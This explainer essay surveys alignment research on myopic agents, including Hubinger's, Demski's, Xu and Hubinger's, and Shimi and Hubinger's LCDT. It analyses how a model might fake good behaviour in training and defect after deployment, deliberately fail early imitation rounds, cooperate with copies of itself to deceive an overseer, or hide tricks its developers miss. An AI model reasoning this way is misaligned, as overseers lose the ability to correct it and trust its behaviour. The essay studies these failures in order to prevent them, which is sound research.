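# Myopia in AI alignment: agents with short horizons and the attempts to define them

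## Why a short horizon was expected to prevent deception

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In this field, an agent is called myopic if it chooses each action for its immediate result and gives no weight to later ones. Since 2019, some alignment researchers have proposed building myopic agents because they worry that a capable model might behave well during training in order to do something else once training stops. That plan would benefit the model only later, so a model that gives no weight to anything past its present task would have no incentive to follow it. Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski, Mark Xu and others developed the idea, mostly in posts and comments on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They agree fairly well on why myopia would help, but much less on how to define it.

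Suppose a model is trained to answer users' questions. A grader scores each answer, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each question and its answer form an episode, a self-contained run of the task after which the environment resets. The score is the reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) uses "reward" for what the training environment gives and "utility" for what the agent is trying to maximize. The two can differ. For example, the grader may reward accuracy while training has produced a model that aims to please the user. As long as the accurate answer is also the pleasing one, nobody can tell from the scores which of the two the model is aiming for.

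An agent's concern for the future is usually written as a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the utility it would get k steps from now by γᵏ, so it picks the action that maximizes u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …, where u₀ is the utility it gets now. Later utility counts as much as present utility when γ = 1, and not at all when γ = 0. Xu and Hubinger call an agent with γ = 0 time-limited myopic (their "discount rate of zero" means γ = 0). If each step is a whole episode, a question-answering model with γ = 0 chooses its answer only for the utility of that answer, and gives no weight to the next question or to what the training program does to its parameters in between.

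### The argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper by Hubinger and colleagues, described deceptive alignment, the danger that myopia was meant to remove. A deceptively aligned agent behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The paper's example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, the update changes its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it avoids modification and can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows all this will therefore pretend during training that its goal is to reach A.

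To keep up the pretense, the robot has to pass up B on the first run. Suppose it discounts each later run by γ. Going to B at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above roughly 0.68. With a lower γ, the robot goes to B during training, where its trainers can see it. The proposal calls for a γ of zero rather than just a low one because a large enough later payoff can outweigh a low γ. A payoff of V two runs away is worth more than a payoff of 1 now whenever V is greater than 1/γ². A model that expects great influence after its release might put V very high, but if γ is zero, no finite V is enough to make it wait.

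Xu and Hubinger illustrate the trade with a single button. An agent that presses it gets +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. If the agent wants reward and weighs both episodes equally, it doesn't press, because pressing would lower its total reward by 9. With γ = 0, it ignores the next episode and presses. Not pressing stands in for deception, because it gives up reward now for more reward later. The designers therefore want an agent that reliably presses, even though pressing lowers its total reward.

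According to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a deceptively aligned agent must have an objective that extends across parameter updates, understand that training selects for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Myopia removes the first condition. A myopic agent has no reason to care how an update changes it, so in the paper's words it "will just always defect", meaning that it pursues its own goal whether or not anyone can correct it. This makes it possible to correct the agent during training. For example, a question-answering model whose goal is to please will give the pleasing answer the first time in training that it differs from the accurate one. The grader then marks the answer down, and the update pushes against the fault.

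This last step works only if the training questions bring out the fault and the grader recognizes it. A myopic model may still have a flaw that appears only in situations training never reached. Hubinger accepted this, and wanted to combine myopia with a task whose goal is safe to pursue and with adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Myopia helps because the model does not work against that search.

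### Hubinger's proposal of 2019

A commenter on Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019) said the earliest use of the term they could find on LessWrong was in Hubinger's August 2019 post, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Corrigibility*. A corrigible system tolerates its developers' corrections, or even assists with them. Hubinger wanted a property that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model, because being certain of a claim about behavior alone requires testing every possible input.

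His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives Paul Christiano's example of how badly testing can fail. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose factors nobody had published. A deceptive model could behave perfectly until the factors appear in its input. Testers cannot write that input because they would have to factor the number first, but someone may well publish the factors while the model is in use.

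Myopia was one candidate for the property to look for. Hubinger described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question, and suggested that a "stop gradient" could keep it myopic. In neural network training, a stop gradient blocks the correcting signal from passing through part of the computation, so training treats that part as fixed. Hubinger, who credits the analogy to the researcher Scott Garrabrant, applied it to an agent that plans with an internal model of the world. The agent's search for the best answer would not run through anything beyond the current question.

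Hubinger thought this type of agent might be fairly common, even though it sounds contrived. An ordinary agent already optimizes in only one direction when it maintains its beliefs, because it changes them to fit the world rather than changing the world to fit them. He also noted that an agent with the block might search for a good policy and find one that lacks the block. The overseer would then have to verify that the agent's own search respects the restriction too.

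Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, argues that an overseer should look for myopia rather than deception itself, because detecting deceptive thinking early enough might be very hard, while myopia rules deception out and may be relatively easy to verify. By then he described myopia slightly differently, as choosing an output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer an idealized human would give, rather than by its consequences. A deceptive model may hide its deception, but it must become non-myopic first, so an overseer who checks often enough could catch that change before the model has any reason to conceal it. This approach depends on tools for reading a model's internals, and Hubinger left open whether the tools or the model would have the advantage.

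Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the August 2019 post that myopia was poorly suited to the problem. He argued that deceptive alignment comes from the incentive to gain power and defect later, so an overseer could check for a property closer to that cause, namely that the model pursues its objective while penalizing itself for becoming more able to achieve it. Turner expected this to reduce capability less than making the model ignore the future altogether, though he was unsure whether the property would carry over to agents that the model creates. Another participant doubted that anyone could set the balance between objective and penalty correctly. A reply pointed to Turner's work on measuring an AI system's impact, which argues that a rough lower bound on how much worse catastrophes are than reasonable plans would be enough.

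Hubinger replied that how much myopia handicaps a system depends on what the developers are training. He granted that the handicap would be large for a system that learns human values and acts on them. But he was interested in amplification, a scheme that trains a model to imitate a human who can consult that same model. He argued that myopia helps there, because a far-sighted imitator would benefit from making the human easier to predict. It could do so by returning a blank string whenever the human consults it, since a human working without help is simpler to copy. A myopic imitator would instead match the human as closely as it can.

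That is a good answer on cost for the one scheme Hubinger had in mind, but it does not answer Turner's point about shape. Turner's penalty on gains in power also has a gap. The robot on the grid gains no new power by going to A and only keeps its goal from being overwritten. Whether the penalty would apply depends on the baseline for measuring the gain.

Another comment in the same discussion argued that an agent that looks only one second ahead would still consume the world's resources in the first half second if that served its goal in the second half. By October 2019, Hubinger himself was saying in the comments on *Defining Myopia* that optimizing only the next reward is not enough to prevent deceptive alignment. He wanted an agent whose objective concerns only its output and ignores the output's effects.

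### Training and cognition

Myopic training rewards each action only for its immediate result. A trained agent has myopic cognition if it is short-sighted when it makes decisions. The argument that myopia would prevent deception depends on myopic cognition. Xu and Hubinger hold that myopic training might produce it but does not guarantee it.

Suppose the grader scores each answer immediately and nothing that happens later affects the score. Two different models could earn the same scores in this training. One gives the best answer it can because it has no other goal. The other has goals for the time after its release, and gives the best answer because a poor one would lead to an update. Training can't distinguish them because they behave the same way and get the same reward. Hubinger made this point in his reply to Turner, arguing that a competitive model might be deceptively myopic instead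 of actually myopic. This is a difficulty for the whole proposal, because a deceptive model would have reason to fake the property that should rule out deception.

Deception is not the only way for the two to come apart. A grader who scores a business email the moment it is written has to judge it by something, and if that something is its likely effect on next month's sales, a model earns high scores by working out next month's sales. Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, put this in exact form. Let M(s, a) be the immediate score for taking action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define a new reward

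R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. For an agent that pursues R with discount factor γ, the long-run value of taking action a in situation s is exactly M(s, a). Every short-sighted scoring scheme therefore has a far-sighted twin that favors the same actions, and doing well under either may take the same long-range reasoning. Hubinger accepts that the link is loose, and finds it plausible that non-myopic training could produce a myopic agent. He does insist that a model imitating a far-sighted planner differs internally from a model that is one. The imitator would reproduce the planner's odd habits, for instance, where a model pursuing the reward directly would drop them.

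In the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger answered a question about how training might encourage myopia in models that nobody can see inside. He said that doing it through behavioral incentives is likely to be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", at least until researchers better understand which solutions training tends to settle on. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives more general reasons for the difficulty. Rewarding a desirable property secures it only on average, and only while the model is used in conditions that resemble its training. A model that plans internally may also end up with a different objective from the one the reward expresses.

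Hubinger's preferred remedy is the method named in that title. An adversary describes a kind of situation in which the model might misbehave, and an overseer with access to the model's internals estimates how likely misbehavior would be. Training then penalizes the model based on that estimate. Ordinary testing fails in the RSA-2048 case because the adversary must construct an actual input, but here the adversary can specify "an input containing the factors" without knowing them. The overseer still has to know what to look for, however, and in 2021 Xu and Hubinger still thought it was unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

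### Competence and goals

Even a model with verified myopic cognition could do great harm by mistake. Xu and Hubinger describe an agent that myopically tries to imitate humans and sees one of them buying paperclips. It concludes that humans acquire paperclips and starts converting the universe into them. The agent has misunderstood what it is copying, but it is not deceiving anyone or waiting for anything. Xu and Hubinger write that myopia does nothing to keep an agent competent in unfamiliar circumstances, and they hope only that it helps with the agent's intentions.

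Myopia is also of limited help with intentions, because it restricts the time span of an agent's goals but not their content. The agent at the button presses it if it myopically wants reward, but an agent that myopically wants not to press the button never does, and so behaves like the patient schemer. A myopic agent can be constructed in this way for any behavior. For any sequence of actions, let the utility at each step be 1 for the action in the sequence and 0 for every other action. An agent that maximizes this utility one step at a time is perfectly myopic and carries out the whole sequence, even if the sequence consists of good behavior in training followed by betrayal. Xu and Hubinger conclude that knowing an agent is myopic is never wholly sufficient to guarantee safety.

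Most such utility functions are too artificial to worry about, but they take "do well at SGD" more seriously. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters in small steps that raise its score. A model could want, at each moment, to do whatever training would favor, without regard for later moments. Such a model would be myopic and perform excellently in training, but by their account it would be unsafe.

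They think this is unlikely to matter in practice, for two reasons. The goal seems more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, so training should find something simpler first. Gradient descent also reaches a model only through small steps that each improve performance, and they do not expect such steps to lead to this model.

Both reasons are judgments about what training tends to find, and Xu and Hubinger offer no experiment for either. A point in *Risks from Learned Optimization* weakens the reason about complexity. A model that can read about its training objective in its input needs to store only a pointer to that objective in its parameters, not the whole objective. If a model has learned from its reading how developers train and grade models like itself, the goal of doing well in training may be fairly simple to represent.

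## Defining myopia by time, and the cases that break the definition

Setting γ to zero is the simplest way to give an agent a short horizon. An agent might instead care about its whole current task and nothing after it, or care about the distant future but keep changing how much it cares. In *Defining Myopia*, a post in his sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski looked for a definition that would cover all of these cases.

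Demski numbers an agent's decisions and rewards in order and writes fₙ(i) for the weight that decision n places on reward i. The agent makes decision n to maximize the sum of fₙ(i)·rᵢ over all i, where rᵢ is reward i. Demski calls an agent absolutely myopic if fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. Such an agent considers only reward n when making decision n, which is time-limited myopia with the cutoff after a single step. If fₙ(i) is 1 whenever n and i belong to the same episode, and 0 otherwise, the agent plans within an episode and ignores everything beyond it.

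Demski's general test is whether the weights can be written as a function of i alone. If they can, the agent gives each reward the same weight in every decision, and its decisions carry out a single plan. If they can't, the agent pursues different goals in different decisions, and he suggests calling the objective myopic. Both examples above are myopic by this test.

### Short horizons and changing plans

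Exponential discounting does not count as myopic by this definition, even though decision n gives reward i the weight γ^(i−n), which depends on n. This weight equals γ^i multiplied by γ^(−n), and multiplying all of one decision's weights by the same positive number doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore acts as if it used the weights γ^i, which depend on i alone. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when each step's weights are a rescaling of the first step's. If the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting meets this condition.

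Exponential discounting is not myopic by Demski's test however steep it is, even with γ = 0.01. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward k steps away the weight 1/(1 + κk), is myopic by the test for any positive κ. With κ = 0.2 per day, an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later it takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. An agent with κ = 0.001 is also myopic by the test, although it is extremely patient and gives half weight to a reward a thousand steps away.

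Demski's test sorts these agents the wrong way round for preventing deception, because it detects changing plans, while the safety argument needs a short horizon. With γ = 0.01, the robot on the three-by-three grid would go straight to its own goal, revealing that goal to its trainers. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.001, it would value waiting at about 2.99 and going straight to its own goal at 1, so it would deceive them. Hubinger said in the comments that he wanted something closer to absolute myopia. Absolute myopia is also more stable. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that expects its priorities to change may sacrifice reward to bind its later self. An absolutely myopic agent wouldn't, because the loss comes now and the benefit later.

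Demski's second definition proposes that myopia is the refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. Here the parties are the agent's own decisions at different steps. Inconsistent agents can miss such improvements. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one. It can collect a reward once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so it waits forever and gets nothing. Collecting at the second step would have been a Pareto improvement, because the first two decisions would each have counted a gain of 2/3 and no later decision would have lost anything.

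This definition covers the first one, because an agent that takes every such improvement behaves as if it had one fixed set of weights. It also covers short-sighted behavior that no set of weights can describe. Demski was still dissatisfied, because it defines a myopic agent only by what the agent fails to do, whereas a set of weights specifies what the agent is trying to achieve. He also saw that a real agent has to discover its situation, so a usable definition would have to be about learning to take the improvements.

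A reader complained that the post left them more confused about myopia. Demski replied that he had been using the word as a "focusing object" and that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty. The LessWrong wiki entry, by Dakara and Demski, is looser than either of his proposals. It describes myopia as a tendency to favor short-term outcomes and, in its most extreme form, to consider only immediate rewards.

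### Forecasts that make themselves true

Demski wanted the broader definition because of the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a bank, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter. Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run tomorrow. A forecast of 10% would keep most depositors calm and a forecast of 99% would make them rush to withdraw, so either forecast would be accurate once published.

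The two forecasts get different scores, however. A standard penalty for forecasts is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. When the published probability p is also the true one, the expected loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). That comes to about 0.325 for the 10% forecast and 0.056 for the 99% forecast. A forecaster that only minimizes its expected loss on this one question will therefore publish 99% and cause the run. It is absolutely myopic, since it sacrifices nothing now for a later gain, but it still manipulates the world. It doesn't need a detailed model of itself, either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, argues that a rough outside view, such as a belief that highly accurate predictors exist, could be enough.

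Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that such a forecaster often won't even be accurate. They study proper scoring rules, under which honesty is the best policy for a forecaster that can't affect the outcome. They write f(p) for the probability of the event after the forecaster publishes p, and call p a fixed point if f(p) = p. In their own bank-run example,

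f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, which is a rescaled squared error, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn 0.82. But the forecaster can do better by publishing 100%. The true probability is then 94.6%, and the expected score is about 0.89. The forecast is wrong by more than five points, but the extra certainty it creates is worth more than the error costs.

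The example is fairly typical. Under mild assumptions about f, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For questions with two possible outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. However, the incentive for accuracy then has to vary exponentially across probabilities, so a model trained this way might forecast badly where the incentive is weak. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even under a rule that forces near-accuracy, the forecaster would still prefer some fixed points to others.

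### Objectives that ignore consequences

As a remedy, Hubinger proposed an objective that concerns only the agent's output and ignores the output's effects. He thought that an objective over states of the world too easily produces an ordinary far-sighted agent. For example, an agent that cares about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. Another commenter added that "output" must mean the result that the agent's code defines mathematically. If it meant the physical state of some memory cells, the objective would again be about the world.

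Demski objected that any goal over outcomes can be rewritten as a goal over outputs. Suppose an agent has a utility function U over world states, and let V(a) be the expected value of U after the agent produces output a. An agent that maximizes V has an objective defined purely over its outputs, but it makes the same choices as an agent that maximizes expected U. Demski guessed that Hubinger meant to allow only simple functions of the output. Hubinger agreed with the objection but doubted that simplicity was the right measure. He meant a function "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

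I think the reply works, but it changes what kind of definition this is.

Two agents could assign the same value to every output, one by working out what each output would cause and the other by comparing it with a fixed standard. Only the second would be myopic in Hubinger's sense. Because these values would be identical, an overseer would have to examine how each agent arrives at them to tell the two apart.

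In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyze how this restriction affects a forecaster. The forecaster picks the forecast p that scores best against its current belief q, treating q as fixed even though publishing p will change it. It can settle only at a fixed point, where forecast and belief agree, so its forecasts are honest. Which fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that repeatedly replaces p with f(p) drifts down to 10% if it starts at 50% and up to 90% if it starts at 70%.

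Such a forecaster doesn't aim for a bank run, but it may still cause one. Hubinger accepted this in 2019, saying he wasn't very concerned as long as nothing adversarial was selecting the prophecy. Treutlein and Hudson are more cautious. They consider these forecasters safer than ones that maximize their score, but think the safest forecaster would predict only things it cannot influence.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warned that even a purely predictive AI effectively gets to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. In a later version of the same design, described by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), training never rewards or selects the predictor for the effects of its published forecasts, though it may learn to forecast those effects. If several forecasts would each come true if published, ordinary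 program code outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

This is a condition on training, so it does not establish whether the trained predictor ignores consequences. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. They prove the bound but only argue that both factors are small. The bound also applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it would not cover a single slightly wrong forecast that starts a bank run.

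### The button and superrationality

The weights an agent puts on rewards also don't determine how it reasons about its own other decisions. Demski's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If such problems come up far enough apart, an exponentially discounting agent may take both boxes each time yet prefer that its future selves take only one, so its plans are inconsistent even though its weights are consistent. Demski concluded that a myopic agent must not cooperate with its past or future selves. If these selves bargained, they would accept Pareto improvements that a myopic agent is supposed to refuse, and the agent would become far-sighted.

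*Open Problems with Myopia* shows how this could happen at the button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. Suppose each episode's agent wants only its own reward and knows that its predecessor reasoned as it does. Superrationality is choosing on the assumption that agents who reason alike choose alike. If the agent presses, it concludes that its predecessor pressed too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it concludes that its predecessor refrained, and its total is 0. It therefore refrains, even with γ = 0. (One sentence of the post has such agents pressing, which is a slip.)

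The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent thinks its predecessor made the same choice with probability s, pressing is worth 1 − 10s and refraining is worth −10(1 − s), so it refrains whenever s is above 0.55. But the argument requires an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about a choice already made. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an act causes, takes its predecessor's choice as settled, so it presses because that gains it 1 whatever its predecessor did.

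The argument can also fail if agents know their episode number. The first agent has no predecessor, so it presses. The second agent knows this, so it can't infer anything about the first agent's choice from its own, and it presses too. The same reasoning applies to each later agent.

Refraining corresponds to deception here, but it's less clear what a deceptive model would gain. Xu and Hubinger suggest that one benefit is existence, since a model that reveals its goal might undergo a large update. Another is release, which is unlikely for any particular version but could be very valuable. A model might reason that it has its present goal only because earlier versions hid theirs, and so hide its own.

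### Not knowing when or who one is

An agent can also refrain without superrational reasoning. Suppose that pressing gives the agent +1 but reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, and that the agent doesn't know what step it is at. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing changes its expected reward by 1 − 10p, so it refrains whenever p is above 10%. Even a CDT agent would refrain, provided that a press after step 1,000 also penalizes the agent that makes it. The agent still cares only about its present reward, but it can't rule out that the penalty applies to that reward.

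The deceptive counterpart is a model that can't tell whether it is in training or already in use. If good behavior in training leads to large gains after release, a model that thinks it may already have been released will treat those gains as ones it may be receiving now. It may then accept a loss to secure them. Giving it a shorter horizon wouldn't help, because its mistake, if it is one, is about which moment is the present.

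Xu and Hubinger make the same point with two players, Alice and Bob. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so each gets the reward for the other's choice.

| Alice's choice | Bob's choice | Alice's reward without swapping | Alice's expected reward with swapping |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 0.5 |
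| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |

Without swapping, defection is only weakly dominant with these payoffs, because Alice does better by defecting if Bob cooperates but equally well either way if he defects. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, she would do strictly better by defecting in both cases. With swapping, cooperation is strictly dominant, and it would remain so if mutual defection paid 0, as it might in a standard version. With the payoffs in the table, any chance of a swap above one in three is enough, so it needn't be as high as 50%.

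To cooperate, Alice only has to be unsure whose action will count as hers. She doesn't have to care about Bob or believe that he thinks as she does. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will occupy. A myopic model that is unsure which of several copies it is could cooperate with the others for the same reason, even to deceive an overseer.

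### Deferring to an earlier self

The last case has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the current agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the current agent −1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that is certain it exists should press STOP, since +1 is better than −1. But the previous agent may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and that agent gains only if its successor presses DEFERENCE. If the current agent might be that simulation, pressing DEFERENCE improves its chance of existing.

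This is a version of counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which an agent pays because, had things gone differently, a predictor would have rewarded it only if it was the kind of agent that pays. The case assumes that the agent values existing, that it doesn't take its existence as given, and that its predecessor can foresee what it will do. Xu and Hubinger think the predecessor may not need to run a full simulation, because it might be able to work out its successor's choice by reasoning alone.

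In a deceptive model, the deferring would happen after release. The released model might infer that it would not exist unless it were disposed to honor the goals of earlier versions, and so pursue those goals, especially if it could partly honor them with little sacrifice. The earlier versions would then have something to gain from deception during training. An earlier version with γ = 0 places no value on what happens after release, but it does value the button's +10, which counts toward its own episode.

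These cases matter less if training discourages the reasoning behind them. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a common method that reinforces individual actions according to the reward that follows, favors defection in prisoner's dilemmas and counterfactual muggings if training includes similar situations. Selecting among whole policies could instead favor collusion. The commenter was more worried about agents that are unsure of their place in the world, because they may earn the same reward in training as agents without that doubt, in which case training would do little or nothing to correct it.

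## Defining myopia by its effect on other agents

In the button cases, agents with no interest in the future still held back. They drew conclusions from what similar agents would do, or they didn't know which moment they were in. Xu and Hubinger therefore proposed restricting how an agent reasons as well as what it wants, and called the result a "dumb decision theory". An agent that follows one would:

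- always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem
- try to cheat on any bargain with agents it can only reason about, because it cannot commit itself in advance
- never doubt who it is
- refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging
- never turn itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never build one

CDT meets most of these demands. Xu and Hubinger say it might meet the one about identity, although a CDT agent unsure what step it is at can still refrain from pressing the button. It clearly fails the demand about self-modification. Suppose a predictor will examine the agent tonight and fill Newcomb's boxes tomorrow. If the agent stays as it is, it will take both boxes and get only $1,000, but if it rewrites itself before the examination to take one box, it will get $1 million. The rewriting causes the gain, so CDT recommends it,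 and the resulting agent may go on to accept the bargains that the list was meant to exclude.

One commenter doubted that building such an agent would be any easier than aligning one. The agent would need the specific belief that no intelligence had arranged the world its makers came from. Certainty about who it is would not be enough, because an agent can be certain that it is in a simulation. The commenter didn't think anyone could yet shape an AI's beliefs that precisely.

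### Lonely causal decision theory

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception but had no exact definition of it, so they looked for a broader property that would exclude deception along with some harmless behavior. A time limit didn't satisfy them because nobody knows how to set one that is long enough for the agent to be useful but short enough to prevent deception. But an agent that deceives someone is trying to change what that person does, whatever the time span. They therefore proposed lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), under which an agent chooses as if it could not change what anyone else does.

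A CDT agent chooses using a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. LCDT also requires every decision node to be marked, whether the decision belongs to a person, another machine or the agent itself at a later time. Before choosing, an LCDT agent finds every path from its present decision to another decision and removes the last arrow on each. For example, if it asks a guard to open a gate, it still expects its request to make a sound, but it removes the arrow from the sound to the guard's choice.

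The guard's choice now needs a probability that doesn't depend on what the agent does. LCDT gets one from a fixed prior π over the agent's own actions:

P*(h) = Σₐ π(a) · P(h | a)

Here P(h | a) is the real probability that the guard does h after the agent does a. Suppose the guard opens the gate 90% of the time when asked and 10% of the time otherwise, and π gives asking a probability of one half. The agent then treats the gate as 50% likely to open whether or not it asks. It picks the act with the highest expected utility in this altered graph, as CDT would. The cuts apply only while the agent is deciding, so it can still learn an accurate model in which its actions influence people.

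Shimi and Hubinger also tried weaker and stronger versions of the cut. In their tests, an agent deceives even if it can see its influence pass through only one other decision. An agent that also cuts the arrows between other agents can't model people who consult each other.

### Two tests for deception

In the iterated imitation problem, an agent tries to match a human's choice between two actions over n rounds. In each of the first n − 1 rounds, it knows what the human will do and earns 1 for a match. A match in the last round is worth K. If the agent failed to match the human in every earlier round, the human copies the agent's action in the last round, so a match is certain. Otherwise the human chooses at random.

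Honest imitation earns n − 1 + K/2 on average, while deliberately failing until the last round earns K. A CDT agent that plans over the whole problem therefore sabotages the early rounds whenever K is greater than 2(n − 1). Shimi and Hubinger set K at 2n, so with ten rounds sabotage earns 20 and honest imitation earns 19. An LCDT agent removes the arrows from its early answers to the human's last choice in its causal model, so it calculates that a deliberate miss loses 1 and gains nothing, and it imitates honestly.

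The other test concerns an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use. At a training node, defecting pays 1 and ends the run, and cooperating leads to the next node. At a deployment node, defecting pays 4, and an agent that cooperates to the end gets 0. With one node of each kind, an agent that defects with probability d at either node expects

d + (1 − d) · 4d = 5d − 4d².

The best value of d is 5/8, which earns about 1.56, while certain defection earns 1. The agent does best if it sometimes gets through training without defecting and then defects later. Shimi and Hubinger give the probability as one third, but that is the answer to the classic absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a driver who can't tell two exits apart gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for passing both. They also suggest that the probability could approach 1 when deployment nodes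 greatly outnumber training nodes. With these payoffs it falls instead, to about 0.24 for one training node and ten deployment nodes, because the agent will have many later chances to defect.

An LCDT agent always defects. At a training node, its action passes through an overseer whose decision the agent treats as fixed, so it expects its choice to make no difference. At a deployment node, defecting yields 4. The agent therefore expects no loss from defecting and defects at the first training node, where the overseer catches it. Hubinger described the purpose of LCDT as making the agent defect in deployment if and only if it defects in training.

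The result depends on the overseer being an agent. One commenter imagined a hostile party that runs a thousand copies of an LCDT agent, uses a simple program to check whether each copy took a particular action, and rewards those that did. The program makes no decisions, so LCDT does not cut the arrow from the agent's action to the program, and an agent that thinks it is probably one of the copies will act to get the reward. The commenter thought the same gap could bring back patient behavior in the training-and-deployment problem.

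LCDT also deals with self-modification, at least in these tests. Rewriting itself would matter to the agent only through its later decisions, and it believes it can't affect those. Shimi and Hubinger therefore expect it to do whatever takes the least effort, which is to leave itself unchanged. But because the agent is only indifferent to self-modification, a small incidental benefit could be enough to make it change itself.

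### Burnt kites and rewired buttons

Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, asked what an LCDT agent expects to happen if it burns a kite that someone is flying. The agent can predict that the kite will be gone. But the flyer's next move is a decision, so the agent can't update the probabilities it assigns to that move, and it still expects the flyer to steer the kite left or right. Collman concluded that the agent could be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the person is still flying it. To avoid the contradiction, the agent would have to believe that its actions change almost nothing, since nearly everything it does affects what somebody can do later.

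Koen Holtman, who has designed agents that plan with deliberately altered models of the world, found this strange but didn't think it ruled out the approach. The altered graph still gives an answer, in which the person mimes flying a kite with a string attached to nothing. But he warned that such a model could lead to ineffective or even dangerous choices. Hubinger accepted the incoherence because it arises only when the agent makes a decision and doesn't interfere with learning.

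Collman replied that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will produce the same output either way. More generally, it would accept any loss that comes through other agents' decisions in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger answered that LCDT is supposed to produce an agent that never deceives, and that aligning it is a separate job. He said that an agent that would delete itself will do so in training, where its developers can see the problem and fix it. Collman granted that LCDT removes the incentive to deceive, but he didn't see how developers would find a version that behaves acceptably, because almost any goal would have such side effects.

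His other example is harder to answer. Suppose a person is about to press button A or button B, and the agent rewires them to swap what they do. This changes the result of the person's decision but not the decision itself, so LCDT allows it. Shimi called this myopic defection rather than deception, since the agent has no reason to hide what it did. But Collman pointed out that it has no reason to reveal it either. If developers train away every trick they notice, only the ones they miss will remain. Shimi agreed that what to do after catching a bad incentive is an open problem, and said that LCDT doesn't try to solve it.

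Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, questioned the LCDT agent's prior over its own later decisions. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that such an agent might start building a paperclip factory if it expects its later self to continue. The agent can't influence that later decision, but it can influence the factory. Suppose the foundations cost 1 and a finished factory is worth 100. The agent will lay the foundations if its prior gives more than a 1% chance that it later finishes the factory. Byrnes argued that an agent that expects to do nothing after this moment won't bother to gather information or think a problem through in steps, while one that expects to keep choosing much as it does now will return to long-term planning. Shimi called this a fair concern for agents that solve problems directly.

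Byrnes also thought that any agent able to build a causal model would realize that the missing arrows belong there. Hubinger replied that the agent should know the arrows exist but not act on them. A critic who claims the agent would abandon LCDT has to show that LCDT itself recommends doing so, and an LCDT agent sees no point in modifying itself. This answers the worry for an agent that already follows LCDT exactly. Another commenter described how an agent that only approximates LCDT might break the rule, by noticing that people did Y 90% of the time when similar agents did X, and then using that statistic to choose.

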